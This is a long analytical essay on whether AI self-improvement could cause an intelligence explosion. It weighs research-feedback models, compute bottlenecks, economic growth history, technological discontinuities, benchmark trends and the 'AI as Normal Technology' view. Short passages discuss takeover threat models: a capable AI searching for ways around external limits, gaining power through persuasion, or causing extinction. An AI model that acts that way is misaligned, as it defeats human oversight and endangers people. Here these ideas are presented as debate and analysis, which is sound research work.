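Here A is the level of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a system can do on a given chip, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can raise A by the same percentage every year, and a higher β makes that percentage shrink faster. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers contribute. Twice as many researchers achieve twice as much if λ is 1, but less than that if λ is lower, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

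Once AI systems do the research, L depends on A. If a new version needs half as much computing power for the same work, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting that into the equation makes the percentage growth rate of A proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r is the number of times software eventually doubles for each doubling of research labour. If r is 1.5, doubling the labour leads to one and a half doublings of software, and so to one and a half doublings of AI labour, which makes each round bigger than the last. If r is 0.7, each round is smaller.

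With λ set to 1, each doubling of A takes 2<sup>(1/r)−1</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 6 or 7 weeks | 4.4 years |

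At r = 0.7, progress slows down even when AI does all of the research, so recursive self-improvement can happen without causing an intelligence explosion. At r = 1, growth is exponential, which Thorstad thinks is often still too slow to count as an explosion.

At r = 1.5, the infinite series of doublings adds up to about 4.8 years. After the tenth doubling, infinitely many more would have to fit into less than six months. This is impossible because any task takes some minimum number of operations, signals cannot travel faster than light, and a company has only so much electricity. As software approaches the best that its hardware allows, further improvements become so hard to find that r drops below 1 and growth flattens out.

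Thorstad gives an example of such an accelerating curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to the growth of world population, and it reached an infinite number of people in 2026. Population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The argument for a break does not depend on infinite growth, however. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set a ceiling but argues that human thought is unlikely to be near it, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. This is a reasonable argument about what is physically possible, but the loop runs on particular software and chips, and their limits may be much closer. Thorstad suggests that some algorithms may already be close to their best possible performance,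 because computer scientists have worked on them for so long. If AI software can become only four times more efficient, the loop ends after two doublings and most people would hardly notice, but if it can become a thousand times more efficient, the ceiling makes little difference to whether there is a break.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Computer chips are the case closest to AI. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at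 the start. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because new ideas become harder to find whoever does the research.

This is a strong argument against models in which β is zero, including Bostrom's best-known model in *Superintelligence*. That model calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its resistance to improvement, and assumes that resistance falls as the system gets more intelligent. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To support the assumption, Bostrom supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but the effort had risen eighteenfold.

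But an explosion can happen with β above zero, as long as β is smaller than λ. In the table's case where r is 1.5, β is two-thirds, so after software doubles, the next percentage point of improvement takes about 1.6 times as much work. Twice as much labour is now available to do that work, so it takes about a fifth less time. Growth therefore speeds up even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

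Thorstad's own figures for chips can go into the same equation. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. So in the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, they got harder quite slowly compared with the progress made. A chip industry staffed by AI might still not grow explosively, because new chips need new factories, and doubling the transistors on a chip may not double the research it can do. But r can be well above 1 even when the return on research is falling, so the fall alone doesn't settle the question.

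A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper made a similar point about economic growth, arguing that standard models with strong diminishing returns still predict accelerating growth once AI can do most tasks. A defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns are only one of its five reasons for doubt and were never presented as decisive, and that people who predict an explosion need a strong argument to overcome those reasons.

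Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he gives the hypothesis a low probability until such evidence appears. Much then depends on which claims count as extraordinary. The claim that general intelligence will increase a thousandfold certainly does. The claim that r for AI software is 1.2 instead of 0.8 does not sound extraordinary, although in the model 1.2 leads to an explosion and 0.8 does not.

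Several people have therefore tried to measure r, but their estimates are rough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in 2025 that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that earlier work gives a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. It also says that this work relies on weak data and on models that omit important factors, and calls the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain.

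The data are weak partly because research labour and computing power grew together. If a laboratory has ten times as many researchers and a hundred times as many chips as it had a few years ago, we cannot tell from its record what the researchers would have achieved without the extra chips. An experiment could separate the two effects, for example by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Without such experiments, mathematical models can look better supported than they are. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which applies a formal model to the question, worried that readers would mistake the formality for evidence.

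### Does intelligence keep up with hardware?

The best chip of 1972 had 3,500 transistors, and the best chip of 2022 had 114 billion. Thorstad remarks that if intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people would say they have. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

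If research ability behaves like this, the loop is unlikely to keep speeding up. With the chip figures, where r is about 5, the loop speeds up only if each doubling of transistors raises the amount of research done by at least roughly 14%. If each doubling adds one unit of research ability, going from 4 units to 5 is a gain of 25%, which is more than enough. Going from 8 to 9 is a gain of only 12.5%, and from then on growth slows.

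It is harder to say whether research ability behaves like this, because the same progress can be a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A player whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore multiplying those odds at a steady rate. Chalmers noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps the logarithm of the first. This objection applies less to errors in weather forecasts, because a degree is the same size everywhere on the temperature scale.

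The objection has less force for software. When a program comes to need half the computing power, its owner can run two copies instead of one, however intelligence is measured. Two copies are not equivalent to one cleverer researcher, and twice as many copies may produce less than twice the output. The equation represents this as a value of λ below 1, which lowers r but does not show that r is less than 1.

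### The computing power that experiments need

A shortage of chips is probably the most serious obstacle to a fast self-improvement loop, because developers usually have to try out a new training method to learn whether it works. Thorstad explains the general principle with a program in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest cannot be sped up at all. The program can then become at most ten times faster. Similarly, if AI systems could do all the reading, thinking and coding instantly, but waiting for experiments had taken up a tenth of the time, research could become at most ten times faster.

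In the equation, a shortage of chips lowers λ. If a company keeps the same stock of chips while the number of its AI researchers keeps doubling, more researchers compete for the same machines. Each doubling might then get only about 40% more done, which is a λ of one half. If β is still two-thirds, r falls from 1.5 to 0.75. Two people could therefore agree on how quickly ideas get harder to find and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because they disagree about how much chips limit research. If experiments set an absolute limit, so that extra researchers eventually achieve nothing, research output stays flat while ideas get harder to find, and growth declines.

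Some commenters on the Harris summary think this understates how well one resource can substitute for another. A laboratory that runs short of data can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. One that is stuck on algorithms can train larger models. Better software should also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. If that effect were strong enough, the supply of experiments would grow along with the supply of researchers, and λ would hardly fall.

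How far this goes is an empirical question. Methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so developers have to pay for some large tests. They also keep increasing the size of their largest models, so a full-scale experiment may cost just as much even though each operation does more. More chips would help, but making and running them takes factories, materials and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

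Another commenter objected that the argument from bottlenecks proves too much, because bottlenecks did not prevent superhuman performance at chess or Go. But those games are unusually well suited to machine learning. A program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, and the result of each is clear as soon as it ends. Training a large language model to test an idea takes far longer and costs far more.

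### What AI had done for AI research by late 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "the takeoff has started". Klainerman quotes this claim but doubts it, and he distinguishes several achievements that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero got better at its games, but humans had designed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests each change on programming problems, and some of the changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests new algorithms, some of which have improved the training of the language model on which it runs. Klainerman argues that none of these systems comes close to self-sustaining acceleration.

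He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals. After some seventy years, chemists have produced many of the components but have not combined them into a cell that copies itself and evolves. Reactions that work separately can fail in the same flask. Work on self-improving AI might likewise produce impressive parts that never combine into a self-improvement loop.

The comparison is useful but omits an important difference. The chemists have to start a process that does not yet exist in their laboratory, whereas AI research is already under way, with people in most of the jobs. Machines can take over those jobs one at a time while the research continues. Research can speed up before machines hold all the jobs, and even if they never do.

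Klainerman also questions whether AI could produce the kind of ideas an explosion would need. Present systems get better at goals that people set for them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. He asks what goal of this sort could have led anyone from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will supply the new ideas and design changes that major advances in AI require.

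If progress in AI depends mainly on such ideas, he has identified a severe bottleneck, but it may not. One of the commenters on the Harris summary says that work inside AI companies is mostly testing many plausible ideas, and that the gains come from many small, largely independent improvements. AI systems could do much of that work without a new Einstein. They might then run out of small improvements and have to wait for somebody's large idea, so the explosion would happen but wouldn't last long.

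The mathematical results of 2026 bear on this, though less directly than they seem to. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. If the account is right, large numbers of copies can contribute to one piece of research, as the L in the equation requires, but their labour is expensive.

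The results give little evidence about whether AI can invent concepts. In mathematics, Klainerman contrasts Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by relating such equations to the symmetries of their solutions. Abel settled the question, but Galois's theory transformed algebra. Klainerman argued that results like those in OpenAI's mass release of 6 October, which already included AI-generated work on the Riemann hypothesis, do not by themselves show that AI will soon be superhuman at mathematics. The certified Riemann proof does not refute him, because no human yet understands it fully enough to say whether it contains anything like Galois's idea. But it weakens any suggestion that AI can solve only problems that are easy for experts.

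Direct evidence about AI research has to come mainly from the companies that do it. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research Claude leads, and has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues were similarly cautious in 2026, calling the feedback "not currently strong enough". But a small effect now is weak evidence of a small effect later, because most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few kinds of work. If AI did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go exactly twice as fast, so a company could hand over nearly half of its research without doubling its pace. On the same assumptions, handing over 90% would make research ten times as fast.

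An AI system may also lead research without speeding it up, since its human colleagues might have finished the project just as soon or not thought it worth doing. And a company has a commercial interest in how capable its own model appears. Stronger evidence would be a series of equally large software improvements, each taking less time than the last, at a company whose staff and stock of chips had stayed the same. AI companies are adding both as fast as they can, so this pattern may be hard to detect even if it exists.

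## What economic history and past inventions show

Outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies, so many forecasters look to the past. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they ask how often similar things have happened before, as well as studying the case at hand. To judge whether AI will be a break in history, forecasters can check whether world economic growth has ever accelerated very sharply over the past several thousand years, and how often a single technology has leapt ahead of its own trend.

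### A series of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled the past two million years as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he relied on population estimates. This is a reasonable substitute because until about two centuries ago nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, and gains in production mostly led to more people rather than richer ones.

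In this account, a new mode begins as a tiny part of the old economy and grows at its own faster rate from the start. Suppose a new sector makes up a thousandth of world output and doubles every year, while everything else doubles every fifteen years. After five years it is about 2.5% of the economy, but after eleven it is more than half, and soon the whole economy is growing at nearly the new sector's pace. Farming seems to have spread this way, with farming populations growing for several thousand years before they outweighed foragers in about 5000 BC.

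Hanson has given more than one set of doubling times. The table compares the round figures in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, with the figures from the model he preferred in 2000. The last two rows divide the industrial doubling time by the two earlier speed-ups.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in the 2008 article | Doubling time in the preferred model |
|---|---|---|
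| Foraging | 250,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, if growth speeds up as much as it did with industry | 3 months | 16 days |
| Next mode, if growth speeds up as much as it did with farming | 3 weeks | 9 days |

The article forecasts a doubling time of "somewhere from a week to a month", which is shorter than its own figures imply. The other model comes closer, but only because its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. Hanson attributes the gap to a slow, unfinished transition in which the industrial mode overtakes the older one only in 2020. If he is right, output should have doubled about every 13 years early this century, but David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, finds that it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

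Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for 2000 with actual growth. World output grew 37-fold over the century. His preferred model forecast 22-fold growth, while a simpler one, which adds up four separate growth modes, forecast 35-fold. The simpler model splits the industrial era into two modes, one from 1730 in which output doubled every 58 years and another from 1903 in which it doubled every 15. This makes some of the past speed-ups between modes much smaller, so the next mode could have a doubling time of anything from about 18 days to four years. A forecast as precise as a doubling time in weeks therefore depends on counting industry as a single mode.

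The pattern is a weaker guide to when the next mode will begin. By the 2008 article's count, the economy doubled nine times under foraging and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry, so a new mode was overdue. The *IEEE Spectrum* article gets a later date, around 2075, by including as an earlier mode the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. It is hard to see how brain growth bears on when an industrial economy will speed up.

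Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to ask whether a still faster growth mode might follow. Hanson became more cautious as he revised it. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, but the later version that Karnofsky quotes says "could see". In the December 2000 abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured in days. "Weakly" is appropriate because the pattern rests on only two past transitions, or three counting brains.

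### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single long acceleration instead of separate modes. If Y is world output, their equation is

dY/dt = a · Y<sup>1+B</sup>

where a and B are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, which is aY<sup>B</sup>. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic.

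Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date. Starting from output Y<sub>0</sub>, the solution of the equation is

Y = (Y<sub>0</sub><sup>−B</sup> − aBt)<sup>−1/B</sup>

The expression in brackets starts above zero and falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero after 1/(aBY<sub>0</sub><sup>B</sup>) years, and Y then becomes infinite because Y equals 1 divided by a power of that expression. The equation for AI software behaves the same way when r is above 1, with each doubling taking a fixed fraction of the time the last one took.

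In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why growth might behave like this. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming let the same land feed more people. Everybody can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a plough, so a larger population produces more inventions and gets more out of each one. Kremer estimated B at about 1 for world population, which means the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. The population curve in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which reached infinity in 2026, has the same form.

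Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) applies the equation to world output and adds random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. The data begin in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and end in 2019 with about $74 trillion. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

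A rough calculation gives a later date than Roodman's. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next should take 13, then 9, then 6, and the whole series of future doublings should take about 41 years and end in 2060. Roodman's date is earlier because his model predicts growth from the size of the economy and doesn't directly account for recent growth rates. Even with data up to 2019, its median forecast for 2020 was 7% growth, about twice the average rate since 2000.

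Output cannot be infinite, so a model that predicts infinite output in 2047 must fail before then. Roodman compares his equation to the old equations of physics, which fail near the speed of light because they leave out an effect that is too small to matter at ordinary speeds. His equation leaves out several things that would matter in a very fast economy. New ideas take time to spread, which doesn't matter when growth is 1% a year but would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. Production uses up natural resources, and when he added that to a simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. People would also change how much they save, spend and conserve. He therefore treats the 2047 prediction as a sign that the economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

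The model also fits the recent past badly. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the earlier data would imply. The choice of data matters even more. Using world population instead of output moves the median date to 2175, and using output per person makes most simulated histories reach infinity by 6600 BC. Roodman has good reasons to prefer total output, which reflects both the number of people and what they can do, but a law of growth should not depend so heavily on which measure is used.

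### Can the ancient figures bear the weight?

Both readings depend on population estimates for times thousands of years before the first censuses. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, wrote that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found that the archaeological datasets he thought best grounded were at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

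Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. If the change was a one-off, there is no long-run trend to extend into the future. The Industrial Revolution would still show that growth can speed up enormously, but one case is little help in predicting when it will happen again.

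Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, agreed that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are close to useless. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would change the conclusion, and the real error could easily be larger. But he pointed out that dropping those centuries also removes some of the main evidence against continuous acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than that model predicts. The data since 1500 are better, and they show growth speeding up over several centuries instead of switching once from one constant rate to another. He also argued that a model with separate modes has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong.

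In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer estimated. Any value above 0 leads to infinity, so the data could count against 1 and still support 0.55. The objection is correct, but poor data make 0.55 doubtful too. Roodman also conceded that growth may speed up in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are over.

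He added that episodic growth does not rule out a singularity. If Hanson's pattern continued, a mode that doubled in days might give way to one that doubled in seconds, and the series would go to infinity much as the smooth curve does. But that requires every mode to produce a faster one, and the record contains at most a few transitions. Economic history is good evidence against assuming that growth will always stay near its present rate, but poor evidence for any particular date of change.

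### Whether AI could restart the acceleration

If economic growth accelerated for thousands of years, we need to explain why the acceleration stopped. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to family size. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From the late nineteenth century, people in rich countries began to have fewer children even as they got richer, which broke this feedback loop. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the same theory can account for both the earlier acceleration and its absence since 1880.

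AI could restore the feedback loop between output and labour, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more AI workers on them without waiting twenty years for children to grow up. In Roodman's example of how strong such a loop can be, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. The extra labour, machinery and skills double its output, and the better technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6. Output reaches 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the first generation. The loop is much weaker if investment cannot increase labour.

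Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. At 30%, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

Labour matters so much because it makes up most of the economy. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson notes that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Even a revolution in manufacturing, by contrast, would cheapen machinery and factories, which make up less than a tenth of the American economy. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, where the tasks people do best are on high ground and the tasks machines do best are under water. The water rises as machines improve. For a long time it covers a little more land each year, but if many human tasks lie on a plateau at about the same height, a small rise can flood most of them at once.

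The main objection is that a few tasks may resist automation for a long time and hold back everything else. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Suppose AI takes over tasks that use 60% of all labour and does them at no cost, and the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. If all the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its old level. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds a little under 5% a year to output and then ends. As with research that has to wait for experiments, the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, and it disappears only when people have no tasks left to do.

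The proportions are not entirely fixed, since people can buy more of what becomes cheap and less of what stays expensive. A family might accept an AI tutor instead of a human one, but it still needs a roof, however cheap legal advice becomes. So the objection is strongest against AI that can do only office work. It also matters whether there is a plateau. Hanson expected one because he thought the first cheap machine minds would be copies of human brains, with human strengths and weaknesses. The AI that people have built was doing research mathematics before it could drive a car in all conditions, which looks more like machines overtaking human abilities in stages.

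In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using ordinary economic statistics to test whether explosive growth is approaching. He focused on how easily computing can substitute for the economy's other inputs. If it substitutes easily, then as computing gets cheaper, productivity growth should accelerate and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income had been rising, but so slowly that it would take about a century to reach the level he associated with explosive growth. His data predate the current generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about what AI will do, but anyone can repeat the tests with new figures.

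Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could raise growth about tenfold. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. But they thought it was too early for anyone to be very confident, because regulation or physical bottlenecks in production might prevent such growth.

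Forecasts still vary enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several of them into growth paths, starting from a historical trend of 2.07% a year. In the most modest, AI adds a total of 1.25% to output over ten years, which an economist could easily miss. In the fastest, which draws on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, growth climbs steadily to 18% a year in 2045. Output would then rise more than sixfold over two decades, compared with about 50% on the historical trend. Aschenbrenner himself thought growth of 30% a year or more was possible. At 18%, output doubles in 4.2 years, slightly too slow to meet the four-year doubling in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

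The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to cause human extinction, as saying that growth "stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Steady economic growth could not count against that forecast, so the case for it has to rest on something other than economic data.

### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines so many activities that a leap in one of them can disappear in the total. AI Impacts therefore looked at single technologies and measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives computer chess as an example. The ratings of the best programs rose fairly steadily until 2007, when they jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of earlier progress. If ratings had been rising by 40 points a year, say, a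 program 200 points above the trend would count as a five-year discontinuity.

By 2020 AI Impacts had examined nearly forty trends. It found ten events that had each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, along with dozens of smaller or less certain jumps. Ten is more than one might expect, but the researchers chose some of the trends because they already suspected a jump. Few of the large jumps changed the world. AI Impacts calls nuclear weapons arguably very important, but not high-temperature superconductors or rocket cars.

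In 2018 AI Impacts also considered whether advanced AI is likely to be an exception. One argument it examined comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have built cities. A small change in the brain seems to have caused a huge change in ability, so a small improvement in AI might do the same.

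AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to build cities, and early humans may not have been much better at surviving and reproducing than other apes. A process that selected for human achievements would probably have produced some creatures only slightly less capable of them than humans. AI developers aim at such abilities, and they have released a long series of intermediate systems, from language models that could barely keep to the subject for a paragraph to ones that help with research. People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them build on what others have learned, rather than to individual brilliance. An AI trained on human writing already has much of that accumulated knowledge, so it may not make the same leap.

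Another argument for a sudden change is that software is easy to copy, so whoever has one advanced AI could soon have millions. But this is true of all software, and most new programs do not cause a sudden change, because each copy replaces an older program that was almost as good. Copying can make a jump larger only if the new system is already far better than the old one. This reply seems right if the jump is measured by capability, but it assumes that the previous system was in wide use. A company could keep several generations of improvement to itself before it released one.

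A third possibility is that smooth technical progress crosses a threshold, as when a gradually improving boat is suddenly able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun that fired at 500 metres a second were a hundred times more useful than a slightly slower one, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to make it. The speed of guns would jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, with a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but no obvious jump in destruction per dollar. The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is, because investors cannot spend in advance on a gain they do not expect.

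AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing that a large jump is much more likely for AI than for other technologies, though it called the question open. It reached the same conclusion about the intelligence explosion, because feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough to dominate everything else. This low base rate is a reason to ask for evidence about this particular loop, but it cannot settle the matter if r turns out to be well above 1.

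### The shape of AI's own trend lines

The same measure can be applied to AI itself, but the result depends on how AI progress is scored. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

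Since then, scores have risen at a nearly constant rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of 17 points in thirteen months, compared with about 16 on the trend since 2024. By this measure, Astra was about three weeks ahead of the trend, which is not a discontinuity.

Between April 2024 and September 2026, the index rose about 17 points more than it would have at the old rate, a gain that would have taken roughly two years at that rate. Somebody who compared only the beginning and end of the period might report a two-year jump, but anyone who followed the index month by month would have seen a faster trend and no single leap.

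Progress looks very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, in the setup the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. If AI had been gaining half a percentage point a year before the release, the rise in those six months would equal more than 120 years of progress at that rate.

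But nobody knows the earlier rate of progress, because the test did not exist. AI Impacts leaves out measures that have only just risen from zero, such as the number of scooters in the world when the first one was built, because almost any gain then looks like centuries of progress.

Even the shape of the rise depends on the scale. If the score is treated as a success rate, the odds of success went from about 1 to 199 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, roughly tripling every month both before and after July. On a scale of odds, the three results lie close to a steady exponential trend, with no jump at Astra. Three points are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a leap in percentage points may not be a leap on another reasonable scale.

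Both yardsticks can mislead. An index that averages many tests can hide a sudden gain in one important skill, such as learning an unfamiliar task, while a single new test can exaggerate it. Both also lack a natural unit. A doubling of world output means twice as many goods and services whenever it happens, but nobody can say whether a 15-point gain on the index in 2026 is as large a gain in ability as a 15-point gain in 2024.

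## The case that AI will change the world gradually

Before an ability that an AI system shows on a test can change how people live, companies have to build products that use it, people have to learn to use those products, and employers have to rearrange work around them. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that these steps will spread the effects of AI over decades, however fast the systems improve. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) treated "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question.

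Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, and they expect AI to have profound effects. They deny only that AI will spread differently from other powerful technologies. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

### From a model to its effects

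Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, explains the argument for gradual change with the example of a language model that can summarise court judgments. The model does nothing for a law firm until somebody builds a legal research tool around it. Lawyers then have to try the tool and learn when to trust it. Finally, firms that bill by the hour need another way to charge for work that now takes minutes, and courts have to decide who is responsible for a made-up citation. This last stage is probably the slowest. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, calls the four stages invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Developers also learn from customers what to build next, so slow adoption can slow invention too.

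The argument has three premises:

1. AI changes the world when people put it to use, which may be long after a laboratory develops it.
2. Use spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and better AI does little to hurry them.
3. Ability does not by itself give an AI system power, because most of the limits on what it can do to the world lie outside the system.

The first two support the conclusion that the economic effects will take decades. The third supports a separate conclusion, that people can keep control of very capable AI without a scientific breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a reader can accept one and reject the other without contradiction.

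Narayanan and Kapoor use "power" to mean the ability to change one's surroundings. A system that can fill in a flawless bank transfer has no power over the money until the bank gives it access to accounts, and a more capable version would still lack that access. They barely discuss self-improvement because, even if a system could rewrite its own code, it could not rewrite the bank's rules in the same way.

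However, people give AI access when it is convenient. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* gave the example of chief executives who leave many of their decisions to AI. They would keep their formal power, but it is not obvious that "normal" describes their position. The external limits also have to hold against a system searching for a way around them, and people who expect AI to take over think a capable enough system would find one.

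Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can test their view of ability. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that forecasting is unlike chess because a trained team with good data and simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as possible, so more computation adds little. The prediction about persuasion matters more for controlling AI, because an AI that can persuade people could gain power through conversation alone.

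### Electric motors in American factories

Electrification is the standard example of slow adoption, and Narayanan used it in the slides for his talk on *AI as Normal Technology*. According to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity that drove machinery in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Motors took roughly two more decades to reach half of factory capacity. Devine (1983) puts them at about 78% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one. The shift to electric motors was perhaps the fastest and most complete of the changes in energy use that he studied.

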